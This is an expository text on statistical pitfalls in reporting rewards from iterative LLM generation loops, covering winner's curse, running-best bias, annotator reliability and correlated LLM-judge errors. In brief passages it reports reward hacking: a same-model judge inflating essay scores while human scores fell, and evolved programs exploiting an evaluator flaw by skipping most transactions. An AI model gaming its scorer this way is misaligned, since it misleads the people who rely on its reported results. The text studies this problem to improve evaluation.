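# Statistical Validity of Reward Reporting in Iterative Generation Experiments

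## Iterative generation loops and the rewards they report

In an iterative generation experiment, a generative model, usually a large language model, produces several outputs for a task. People or an automatic scorer give each output a numerical reward, and those rewards shape the next round of outputs. Researchers use this procedure to improve essays, instructions, computer programs and language models themselves. The usual evidence of success is a graph of reward rising over successive rounds. The line may rise because the outputs got better, because the experimenter plotted the highest score so far, which cannot fall, or because a few hundred noisy ratings happened to drift upward.

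### The loop and its main forms

In each round, the model produces K candidates for each of M prompts, where a prompt is one task. A human or automatic scorer then gives each candidate J ratings. A rule uses the ratings to select some candidates, or turns the ratings into feedback such as written criticism or training data, and the next round starts from the result. A run consists of T rounds. To learn how much chance affected the outcome, an experimenter can repeat the process from the same starting point, for R independent runs.

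Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe a very simple iterative generation loop, the keep-if-better loop. It keeps one current artifact, such as an instruction to a model. In each round, a proposer writes K rewrites of the artifact (four in their experiments), and the loop scores the rewrites and the current version on the same small set of tasks. The best-scoring rewrite replaces the current version only if it scores higher.

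The main forms of the loop are these:

- Best-of-N sampling: the model draws N independent responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it. This is a loop with a single round.
- Self-refinement: a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it until some stopping condition holds, the scheme of *Self-Refine* (2023).
- Prompt optimization: the candidates are instructions. The optimizer of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, shows a model earlier instructions with their accuracies and asks for better ones, up to eight per step.
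- Evolutionary program search: a language model mutates the better programs in a population and an evaluator runs and scores the offspring, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe for the AlphaEvolve system.
- Repeated preference training: the model generates K responses per prompt, a preference model picks the most and least preferred, and training on those pairs changes the model's weights before the next round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) gives the procedure.

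Iterative generation experiments vary a good deal in size. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), on control programs for mobile networks, starts from 16 programs and goes through 12 rounds of 4 proposals each, with ten runs per configuration. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) trains a small Llama model for three rounds.

The value of the scorer's numbers as evidence depends on what else the loop used them for. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt optimizer that splits its training data in two. It tries each new instruction on a small batch from the first part and, if the instruction beats its parent there, scores it on the whole second part. At the end it returns the instruction with the highest average on the second part. That average is a selection score, because the loop used it to choose what to keep. A held-out score comes from tasks or ratings that played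 no part in any choice, and Agrawal and colleagues mark theirs separately on their graph. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark in which models write optimization programs, also separates the two. Its loop uses about five demonstration instances, and the model never sees a larger set kept for evaluation. The separation in *TPMM-DPO* is only partial, because the test prompts are new but the reward model that scores the outputs also picked the training pairs.

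The score used to choose a candidate overstates that candidate's quality on average, an effect known as the winner's curse. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, the final overstatement was 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop selected on only 16 tasks.

A scorer can also have errors that fresh data from the same scorer would not reveal, however much is collected. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had a language model edit 23 college application essays over five steps, with a second copy of the same model as judge. Three human annotators graded every version against the same rubric. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores stayed high at the last step while the human scores dropped. When the judge could not see the editing history, its scores were close to the human ones. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and both models are old,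 so the size of the effect is dated. The result is still a good reason to define the target independently of the scorer in the loop. The true reward of a candidate is the average score it would get from unlimited ratings by the intended population of annotators.

### An example in which nothing improves

Suppose an experimenter runs a loop with M = 20 prompts and T = 8 rounds, and each round produces K = 8 candidates per prompt. That makes 160 candidates a round and 1,280 in the run. One annotator rates each candidate once, on a scale from 0 to 10.

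The true rewards average 5, with a standard deviation of 1 among candidates, so about two thirds of candidates have a true reward between 4 and 6. Each rating adds an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1, so a candidate worth 6 can easily get a 5 or a 7. Initially, all prompts are equally hard. In the base case the generator does not improve, so the candidates of round 8 come from the same distribution as those of round 1. Any rise in a reported figure therefore comes from how rewards are measured and reported.

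Variances, the squares of standard deviations, add when the parts are independent, so the observed scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. Half of that variance reflects real differences between candidates, so the reliability of a single rating is 0.5. Automatic judges have roughly this reliability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put the same questions to language-model judges repeatedly and attributed 55.3 per cent of the variance in scores to stable differences between questions and 44.7 per cent to noise within a question. The comparison is loose because answers to different questions probably differ more than eight candidates for one prompt do. If so, assuming equal variances would be generous.

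The example also simplifies by assuming that scores roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Real annotators give whole numbers, and their scores often cluster near one end of the scale. A normal distribution also has no upper or lower limit, so it would put about one score in 2,500 outside the range from 0 to 10. The simplification has little effect on averages, but it matters more for the best and worst scores because they depend on the tails of the distribution.

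### Best, average, worst and running best

Experimenters usually summarize a round with one of four numbers. The table gives each for the base case, calculated per prompt and then averaged over the 20 prompts.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Round 1 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | How good is a typical candidate? | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Best | What is the top score among K candidates? | 7.0 | 7.0 |
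| Worst | What is the bottom score among K candidates? | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Running best | What is the top score in any round so far? | 7.0 | 8.3 |

The average reward suits someone who will use one output without checking it. Yang and colleagues plot it, with the standard deviation across the instructions of each step, while their table of results lists the top instructions. The best reward suits someone who can generate several outputs and choose among them. The worst score suits someone who cannot risk a bad output. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had a model answer 60 clinical cases ten times each, and averaged the lowest score among k of the ten answers to gauge the risk of very poor advice.

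These figures can differ widely for the same model. *CARM* (2026) reports on sixteen responses per problem from three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One model gets 70.42 per cent of its responses right. At least one of its sixteen responses is right on 88.26 per cent of problems, and all sixteen are right on 44.38 per cent. A "best" or "worst" reward therefore means little unless the number of candidates is reported with it.

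The reported best score also depends on the pool of candidates it is taken from. If the experimenter in the example took the highest score among all 160 candidates in a round, rather than the highest for each prompt, the reported best would be about 8.8 instead of 7.0, even though the outputs would be the same.

Unlike the other measures, the running best cannot fall. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the maximum over all scores up to a given round, and adding scores never lowers a maximum. In the base case, it gains 1.3 points over eight rounds even though the generator does not change. The gain shrinks from about half a point in the second round to 0.07 in the eighth, which looks like fast early learning followed by fine-tuning.

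Curves of that shape are common in program search. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) plots the score of the best program over 100 iterations, and in every domain most of the gain comes within the first five. In all domains but one, the best program appears at iteration 50 or later, which the paper takes as a sign that those domains need sustained exploration. That may be right, but if a generator never changed and no two scores tied, the best of 100 iterations would be equally likely to fall on any of them, with a 50% chance of falling in the second half. A late record by itself is therefore weak evidence that the search was still learning. The gain over the starting program, which ranges from +0.009 to +0.484 across domains, is better evidence.

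### Where the variation comes from

Scores differ because some prompts are harder than others, the model produces different candidates for the same prompt, annotators rate the same candidate differently, and whole runs take different paths.

How much of the variance comes from prompts and how much from repeated sampling depends on what is being scored. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) drew 100 samples from each of 12 models on each of 10 creativity prompts. For the originality of the outputs, prompts accounted for 36 per cent of the variance and repeated sampling from one model for 11 per cent. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for 4 per cent and repeated sampling for 34 per cent. The rest came mostly from the choice of model. Experimenters therefore have to estimate these shares on their own task rather than take them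 from another paper.

Averaging reduces only the source of variation it averages over. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers right-or-wrong questions whose difficulty is evenly spread. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the choice of questions still contributes. A judge's consistent tendency to score high or low can likewise remain after averaging over tasks. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), this tendency accounted for over 94 per cent of the variance of the benchmark score on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, at the default setting. Differences between tasks caused more variance in individual observations, but averaging over many tasks had mostly removed it.

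Variation between runs is easy to overlook because a single run cannot show it. Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary search strategies on five tasks, with forty runs of 200 rounds each. On one task, the strategy that ranked last when judged by a single run ranked first when judged by the best of forty. On another, one strategy's expected best score rose from 4,766 with one run to 21,277 with forty. In two of those forty runs, the programs exploited a flaw in the evaluator by scheduling one transaction out of 100 and skipping the rest. A researcher who had only three of the forty runs would have had an 85 per cent chance of seeing neither. Georgiev and colleagues were more careful in one of their tests of AlphaEvolve, plotting averages of 10 to 100 experiments per setting.

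### Standard error, confidence interval and power

Every figure in a reward graph comes from a sample but is used to support a claim about a larger population. The average score in round 3 describes 160 particular candidates, while the claim "the model is better in round 3" covers all the candidates the model could have produced in that round, and usually prompts beyond the 20 in the experiment. Miller makes this distinction for benchmarks, treating the questions as a draw from an unseen population of possible questions and the observed average as an estimate of that population's average.

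*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, another 100 questions from the same source could easily reverse the order, because the number right has a standard deviation of about 5.

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample figure and the quantity it estimates. For the average of n independent scores, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of n. In the running example, it is 1.41/√160, or about 0.11. The experimenter needs four times as many scores to halve it.

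A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the sample average to 1.96 above it. If round 3 averages 5.10, the interval is 4.88 to 5.32. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true average.

Both formulas require independent scores. The 160 scores in a round are independent only because the example assumes that all prompts are equally hard. If difficulty varied, the eight candidates for a prompt would share its difficulty, so they would provide less information than eight independent scores for any claim about prompts beyond those 20. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with related questions, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

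Showing improvement requires comparing two rounds. Each round's average has a standard error of 0.11, so the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of √2 × 0.11, or about 0.16. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 0.31 points. If there is no improvement, two rounds chosen in advance will still differ by more than this about 5 per cent of the time.

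Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. In the example, a true gain of 0.31 points would reach significance only half the time, because the observed gain falls below the true one as often as above it. For 80 per cent power, the true gain would have to be about 0.44 points.

Benchmarks have the same problem. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50 per cent accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the analyst treats their results as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

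Low power also makes statistically significant results overstate the true gain. If the true gain were 0.2 points, the experiment in the example would reach significance about one time in four, and the observed gain in each of those cases would be at least 0.31 points.

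## Measuring reward with annotators: noise, disagreement and the number of ratings

The single error term in the running example stands for several sources of error in a real experiment, and collecting more ratings reduces only some of them. How many ratings to collect, and from how many people, depends on which source is largest.

### The parts of a rating

A simple model of a rating adds four terms:

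rating = true reward + severity + taste + random error

Severity is how far an annotator's scores lie above or below other annotators' scores across all candidates. Taste is specific to one annotator and one candidate. For example, an annotator who dislikes long answers will score a long answer lower than a colleague who doesn't mind the length. Statisticians call this the annotator-by-candidate interaction. Random error is how much the score would change if the same annotator rated the same candidate again without remembering the first score.

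The true reward is defined as an average over a whole population of annotators, so individual differences in severity and taste cancel out across that population, but they may not cancel out across the three or four people an experimenter hires.

These terms vary considerably in size. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for second-language education, severity accounted for 27 to 33 per cent of the variance in practitioners' ratings. Training probably reduces differences in severity. On the student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the two trained human raters of each essay set differed in average severity by only 0.7 to 1.0 per cent of the score range. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) measured something close to taste, which was how much each rater's strictness changed from one teaching scenario to the next. In one task it hardly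 changed, and in the other the human raters fluctuated much more.

If each annotator rates each candidate only once, no analysis can separate taste from random error. Separating them requires a second, blind rating by the same annotator. Suppose that in the running example all annotators are equally severe, and the error variance of 1 consists of 0.6 from taste and 0.4 from random error. Two ratings of a candidate by the same annotator would then typically differ by √(2 × 0.4), or 0.89 points, and two ratings by different annotators by √2, or 1.41 points. The larger difference between annotators is the evidence that they really disagree.

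The split also determines how much extra ratings help. Ten ratings by one annotator reduce the random part of the error variance from 0.4 to 0.04 but leave the part due to the annotator's taste at 0.6, while one rating from each of ten annotators reduces the whole error variance to 0.1.

So differences in taste act like noise when estimating an average, provided that each new rating comes from a new person. But how much readers disagree is also a fact about the candidate. Suppose everyone gives one essay a 5, while half the readers give another essay a 2 and the other half an 8. Both essays have a true reward of 5. More ratings make both averages more precise, but they don't reduce the disagreement about the second essay. If a loop gradually replaced uncontroversial essays with divisive ones with the same average, a graph of average reward would show no change. Where that matters, the experimenter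 can report the variance between annotators on the same candidate, after subtracting the random error estimated from repeat ratings.

### Two agreement coefficients

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures reliability, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between candidates. In the running example, the ICC for a single rating is 0.5.

Papers report the ICC in two versions. Absolute agreement counts differences in annotator severity as error, and consistency ignores them. If the annotators in the example also differed in severity with a variance of 0.5, absolute agreement would be 1/2.5, or 0.40, and consistency would stay at 0.50. Consistency is the right choice if the same annotators rate every candidate, because a harsh annotator then lowers all the scores equally. If different people rate different candidates, a candidate can lose because it drew a harsh annotator,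 so absolute agreement is the right choice. A paper also has to state whether its ICC describes one rating or the average of several, since averaging raises it. Occasionally an analyst treats annotators rather than candidates as the groups. The coefficient then measures the share of variance due to severity, so a high value is undesirable.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

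For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same candidate. The chance figure is the average squared difference between two ratings picked at random from the whole data set. In the example these are 2 and 4, so alpha is 0.5, the same as the ICC. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when two ratings of the same candidate differ as much as ratings of unrelated candidates do. It can be calculated with missing ratings and any number of annotators, and with a different measure of disagreement it also works for ranks and categories. Alpha has no convenient formula for its uncertainty, so *L2-Bench* calculated confidence intervals by resampling the data 500 times.

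Both coefficients depend on how much the candidates differ, which is a problem in iterative experiments because the loop often makes outputs more alike. If the standard deviation of true reward among candidates fell from 1 in the first round to 0.5 in the last, reliability would fall from 0.50 to 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, even if the same annotators worked just as carefully. A falling alpha over rounds therefore does not prove that annotators got worse, and an alpha from another data set is weak evidence of reliability in this one.

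Neither coefficient measures correctness, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other, and that agreement raises both coefficients. A low coefficient does not necessarily ruin an experiment, because the average of many unreliable ratings can be reliable.

### Reliability with more ratings

Averaging J ratings from different annotators divides the error variance by J. The Spearman-Brown formula expresses the result as a reliability, where r is the reliability of one rating:

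reliability of J ratings = J × r / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, three ratings give 1.5/2 = 0.75 and five give 2.5/3 = 0.83.

| Ratings per candidate | Reliability | Standard deviation of the error in a candidate's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

Adding ratings brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from one rating to three raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.75, while going from five to ten adds only 0.08. Reaching 0.90 takes nine ratings.

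The formula holds if the errors of different ratings are independent and equally large. Ten ratings from the same person or ten calls to the same model break that condition. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, extends the calculation to several sources of error at once. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used it to predict how well different numbers of tasks and raters would measure a student's writing. With two tasks and two raters, the coefficient, which is interpreted much like a reliability, was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Adding tasks raised it for both. With a single human rater, a test needed at least four prompts per task type to reach the target. Extra raters can't remove the error that comes from which tasks a student happened to get.

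To use the formula, an experimenter first has to estimate r, which requires two ratings for at least some candidates. The estimate is rough unless many candidates are rated twice. With 40 such candidates and a true r of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.12, so the estimate could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. With 160 candidates, the standard error is about 0.06.

### More candidates or more ratings per candidate

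A project that can pay for a fixed number of ratings has to choose between rating many candidates once and rating fewer candidates several times. For the average reward of a round, the arithmetic favours many candidates. In the running example, 160 ratings spread over 160 candidates give the round's average a standard error of 0.11. With five ratings each on 32 candidates, it is 0.19. The scores of those 32 candidates are more accurate, but there are too few of them to represent what the model produces. (A full plan also has to count the cost of generating candidates, which this comparison treats as zero.)

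Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translations from English into German and Chinese. Each language pair had 181 source documents and 13 or 15 translation systems, and three professional translators marked the errors in every translation. The researchers simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a repeat would confirm the results. A repeat counted as a confirmation only if every significant difference between systems in one study pointed the same way in the other. With the same total number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per translation on half as many documents. The researchers could not test more than three ratings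 per translation because they had collected only three.

Simulations by Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* suggest the opposite. They fitted a statistical model to human ratings of offensive and toxic comments, then used it to generate artificial ratings for any number of items and ratings per item. They simulated one AI model whose ratings had the same distribution as the human ratings and another whose distribution differed slightly, and checked which combinations of items and ratings per item were enough to tell the two apart. With the total number of ratings fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than collecting fewer ratings on more items. When they measured quality by the average distance between a model's mean response and the human mean, they needed at least 25 ratings per item even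 with 1,000 items.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for categorical rather than numerical ratings, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They used five data sets, totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, and between 1 and 500 ratings per item. The best design depended mainly on the measure. For accuracy, where the majority label counts as the right answer, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five data sets, and the exception had twelve categories. For total variation, which compares the full spread of labels, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 40 to 240, and a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on every data set.

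*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by two of the same researchers, summarizes this work as showing that the usual 3 to 5 raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than 10. That is fair for measures of the spread of opinion but would be poor advice for accuracy, where their own results mostly favour a single rating. Even for total variation, the best number of ratings depends on whether the experimenter wants a small p-value or a narrow confidence interval. The designs with the smallest p-values had at least 40 ratings per item, but those with the narrowest confidence intervals had 1 to 8 on the real data sets.

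All of these simulations treat the ratings of different items as unrelated, although in practice one person rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampling real data that tracked each annotator across items. One data set, DICES, has 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. When the metric was the average distance between the model's and the humans' label frequencies, the best number of ratings per conversation rose from 40 to 100 once the resampling kept each annotator's ratings together. In a collection of toxic comments, where the same annotators had rated batches of 20, the best number per comment rose from 9 to 20, and the total number of ratings required doubled. When the metric was accuracy on the same comments, the required total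 rose from 500 to 2,500, though one rating per comment remained the best design.

The exact figures are tentative. The search stopped at 100 ratings per item, so the best number for DICES may be higher. With a smaller difference between the simulated models, the best number for toxic comments rose from 8 to 10 rather than from 9 to 20. The need for a larger total seems more reliable, because it recurs across measures and in both settings.

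Much of the apparent contradiction between these results comes from what each study calculated. The translation study averaged scores. Errors above and below the truth cancel in an average, so noisy scores for individual items do little harm if there are enough items. Distances cannot be negative, so they do not cancel. Suppose a perfect model and the human annotators both give scores with an error of 1 point. With one rating from each per item, the average distance between them is about 1.13 points. If another model is biased by 0.3 points, its average distance is only about 0.03 higher. With 25 ratings per item, the noise shrinks and the gap between the two models grows to about 0.12. For a total of 2,500 ratings, the standard error of the gap is about 0.02 whether 2,500 items are rated once or 100 items are rated 25 times, so the bias is barely visible in the first design and obvious in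 the second.

How the analyst combines ratings matters for a similar reason. Homan and colleagues also tried counting the items on which one model beats the other, and this measure benefited more from extra items. A small change in an item's score often doesn't change which model wins that item, so a more precise score helps less.

The kind of disagreement differs too. Professional translators followed a detailed scheme of error types, whereas people who judge toxicity disagree because their opinions differ. If the goal is to measure the spread of opinion, one rating per item gives almost no information. When a few annotators rate every item, adding items cannot average out the habits they share, which is why the 2026 study called for more annotators.

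A reward experiment usually has no reference set of human answers. Annotators score the outputs directly, which Homan and colleagues say would require a different measure from theirs. The translation study is a closer guide for estimating the average reward of a round. Following it means collecting one rating per candidate for as many candidates as possible, with a subset rated twice to estimate reliability. The other uses of ratings need more per candidate. Measuring how divisive the outputs are requires many opinions on each. Picking a single winner also requires more ratings, because a loop that relies on noisy scores tends to pick a candidate whose score is too high by chance.

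### When annotators change or drift between rounds

Experimenters often collect ratings as each round finishes, because the next round depends on the scores. But this confounds differences between rounds with any differences in who rated them and when.

Suppose four annotators share each round of the running example, rating 40 candidates each, and their severity varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. This adds an error of 0.5/√4 = 0.25 points to the round's average, and rating more candidates does not reduce it. The error cancels when the experimenter compares rounds if the same four people rate every round with constant severity. If new people rate each round, the standard error of the difference between two rounds rises from 0.16 to 0.39. An analyst who ignored annotator severity would then find a "significant" change about 40 per cent of the time when nothing had changed, instead of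 5 per cent.

Keeping the same annotators does not solve the problem if their standards drift. They may grow more lenient as they get used to the style of the outputs, or stricter as they learn to spot faults. If their ratings rise by 0.05 points a round through leniency alone, the average reward will be 0.35 points higher in round 8 than in round 1, which is more than the 0.31 that counts as significant in the example. The graph would show a smooth, plausible rise, and no test applied afterwards could separate it from real improvement, because both would happen over the same rounds.

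The remedy is to score all rounds together after the run ends. The experimenter removes round numbers, dates and file names, shuffles the candidates and gives each annotator the same mix of rounds. Any drift during the scoring session then affects early and late rounds equally.

Riley and colleagues tested a related precaution, having one annotator rate every system's translation of the same document. In the English-German data this roughly doubled the stability of the results compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each annotator an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though generally less. The equivalent in a loop is to have the same person rate a prompt's candidates from all rounds. In the running example each prompt has 8 × 8 = 64 candidates, so four annotators could each take five prompts and rate 320 candidates. An annotator's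 severity or dislike of a topic could not then bias the comparison between rounds.

Standardizing the scores afterwards is a weaker substitute, and it can distort comparisons between rounds. The usual method subtracts each annotator's mean score and divides by that annotator's standard deviation. Riley and colleagues recommend it only weakly, because it helped most in studies that did not follow their other advice. If each annotator had rated only one round, standardizing would set every round's average to zero, erasing any real improvement along with the differences in severity. The method is safe only when all annotators have rated comparable mixtures of rounds.

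In joint scoring, the experiment collects one set of ratings while the loop runs, to choose candidates, and a second set at the end, to report results. In the example, a complete second set doubles the number of ratings from 1,280 to 2,560. Rescoring only rounds 1 and 8 adds just 320 ratings, which is enough for a claim about the start and the end but not about the rounds in between. Using fresh ratings also avoids most of the winner's curse. Blinding is imperfect, because annotators may guess which round a candidate comes from if later candidates are visibly longer or more polished.

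Anchor items, which are candidates that reappear unmarked in every scoring session, provide a check on drift. Their true rewards don't change, so any trend in their scores reflects the annotators. They also supply the repeat ratings needed to separate taste from random error. But a handful of anchors is not enough to correct the scores. Suppose, as before, that random error has a variance of 0.4 and that the same annotators return. Twenty anchors rated once in each of two sessions then measure the change in severity with a standard error of 0.20. A drift of 0.35 would go unnoticed more often than not, and subtracting such a rough estimate would add noise to the comparison. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 320 anchors. Anchors therefore work best as a check within joint scoring, and as a fallback when joint scoring is impossible. They should include poor, average and excellent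 candidates, since annotators may drift at only one end of the scale.

### Model judges as annotators

Automatic judges also differ in severity and taste, and their scores contain random error. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared model judges with trained human raters on the same essay sets. The gap between the harshest and the most lenient judge was 15 to 33 per cent of the score range, against 1 per cent or less between the two humans. On the running example's 10-point scale, that would be 1.5 to 3.3 points, several times the gain the experiment could realistically detect.

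Experimenters often choose a judge by its correlation with human scores, but correlation doesn't measure severity. On one scale from 0 to 1,000, the judges' average scores spread over 219 points, yet every judge's correlation with the human total lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores may not correct for its severity, because in an exploratory analysis the judges' severity varied with the quality of the essay. If the candidates in a loop improve, round 8 could need a different correction from round 1.

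There is also evidence of something like taste, in that a model can be unusually severe on some items and lenient on others. *Rating the Raters* (2026) examined nine models that rated comments on ten rubric items related to hate speech, and looked for items on which a model was more or less severe than its general level would predict. Of the 90 combinations of model and item, 30 showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce four or five at the usual 5 per cent level. The models seemed to apply the severe rubric items more literally than humans did, and the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

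Changing the judge in the middle of an experiment is like hiring a new annotator. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of increasing size or later release on four data sets. No judge was the best on all four. Consecutive releases of one commercial model, MiniMax, differed in accuracy by at most 0.022 on pairwise comparisons, and none of those differences was significant. An upgrade may well do little harm, but judges with similar accuracy can still differ in severity. The experimenter can avoid this risk by using one fixed version of a model judge, with one prompt and one set of settings, to score all 1,280 candidates again at the end. This would cost far less than using human annotators.

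More often, an experimenter asks the same judge five times, averages the answers and reports a score with "five ratings". Averaging reduces random error but not the error from the judge's taste, which every call shares. In the earlier example, the true reward has variance 1, taste 0.6 and random error 0.4. The true reward then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.6 + 0.08), or 60 per cent, of the variance in the five-call average. Unlimited calls would raise this only to 62.5 per cent, while five independent human annotators would reach 83 per cent. The Spearman-Brown formula would give the five calls a reliability of 0.95, which is too high because the correlation between two calls, (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, includes their shared taste.

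Repeated questioning suggests that language-model judges have a reliability of roughly 0.5, and the same caution applies to this estimate. A judge's stable quirks are counted as real differences between items, so the estimate is an upper limit on how well the judge measures true reward.

Measured correlations for repeated calls are often higher than in this example. Yang, Hou and Yang sampled the same judge several times and took the majority verdict. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the errors of repeated calls correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of votes:

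effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

By this formula, five calls to a Qwen3 judge are equivalent to at most about 1.05 independent votes, and five calls to a MiniMax judge to about 1.3 or 1.4. On LLMBar, predictions of jury accuracy had a median error of 0.008 when they accounted for the correlation between votes, and 0.078 when they assumed the votes were independent.

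The formula for effective votes has the same denominator as the Spearman-Brown formula, but its correlation is between the ratings' errors, whereas Spearman-Brown assumes that whatever the ratings have in common is true reward. An experimenter cannot separate shared error from true reward using the ratings alone, and needs some candidates whose quality is known from another source, usually a set of careful human ratings.

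Combining different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs, each already labelled by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. The same measure gave 5.79 for human annotators. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and its best member alone on 71.8 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never all be wrong together.

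Several of Kohli's judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The three judges were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. Ten setups built from five small open models were equivalent to 3.75 independent votes on the same pairs but were right only 63 per cent of the time. Greater independence therefore doesn't make up for low accuracy. The majority vote of the three frontier models was right on 93.3 per cent of the pairs, while a mixed panel of eleven judges, equivalent to 3.83 independent votes, was right on 91.5 per cent.

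The two studies also illustrate why agreement is weak evidence of correctness. Kohli's nine judges agreed more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55) than Hossain and colleagues' ten small-model setups (0.20), but they provided fewer effective votes. An experimenter who chose between the panels by alpha alone would have picked the more redundant one. The tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

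Shared errors can also produce false significance. If ten judges score 100 candidates, a careless analysis treats the 1,000 scores as independent data points. Hossain and colleagues ran that analysis on samples of 100 response pairs and found a significant difference in 79 per cent of the samples. When they treated each pair as a single observation, the figure fell to 52 per cent. In one sample, the difference was 2.03 standard errors under the first analysis, just past the threshold for significance, and 1.52 under the second, well short of it. The safe procedure is to average the judges' scores for each candidate and use the number of candidates as the sample size. This corrects the standard error but does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

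Such a bias matters most when the judge's scores also determine which candidates the loop selects. If the judge stays the same, constant severity cancels out when rounds are compared, but a preference unrelated to quality does not. Selecting for high scores favours candidates that fit the preference as well as candidates that are better, and the average score rises either way. Human ratings from only the first round would miss this, so the human check has to include candidates from late rounds, after repeated selection by the judge.

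## Average reward: how many prompts, candidates and runs

The average reward of a round gets more precise as an experiment collects more scores, but by how much depends on where the extra scores come from. If each of M prompts has K candidates, and each candidate has J ratings from different annotators, then

variance of the average = P/M + C/(M × K) + E/(M × K × J)

Here P is the variance in average true reward between prompts, C is the variance in true reward among candidates for the same prompt, and E is the error variance of one rating. The standard error is the square root of this sum. Extra ratings reduce only the last term, extra candidates reduce the last two, and extra prompts reduce all three.

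In the running example all prompts are equally hard, so P is 0 and the variance is 1/160 + 1/160 = 0.0125, which gives the standard error of 0.11. If difficulty varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the first term would add 1/20 and the standard error would rise to 0.25. Four fifths of the variance would then come from the choice of prompts, and collecting more ratings would not reduce that part.

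### Scores for the same prompt are not independent

Each score has a variance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Candidates for the same prompt share its difficulty, so their scores have a correlation of 1/3 here. The effective number of scores is therefore 160/(1 + 7 × 1/3) = 48, and the standard error is √(3/48) = 0.25. An analyst who ignored the prompts and treated all 160 scores as independent would report a standard error of √(3/160), or 0.14.

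Pooling several ratings of each candidate has the same effect. With equally hard prompts, pooling three ratings per candidate gives a standard error of 0.065 instead of 0.091.

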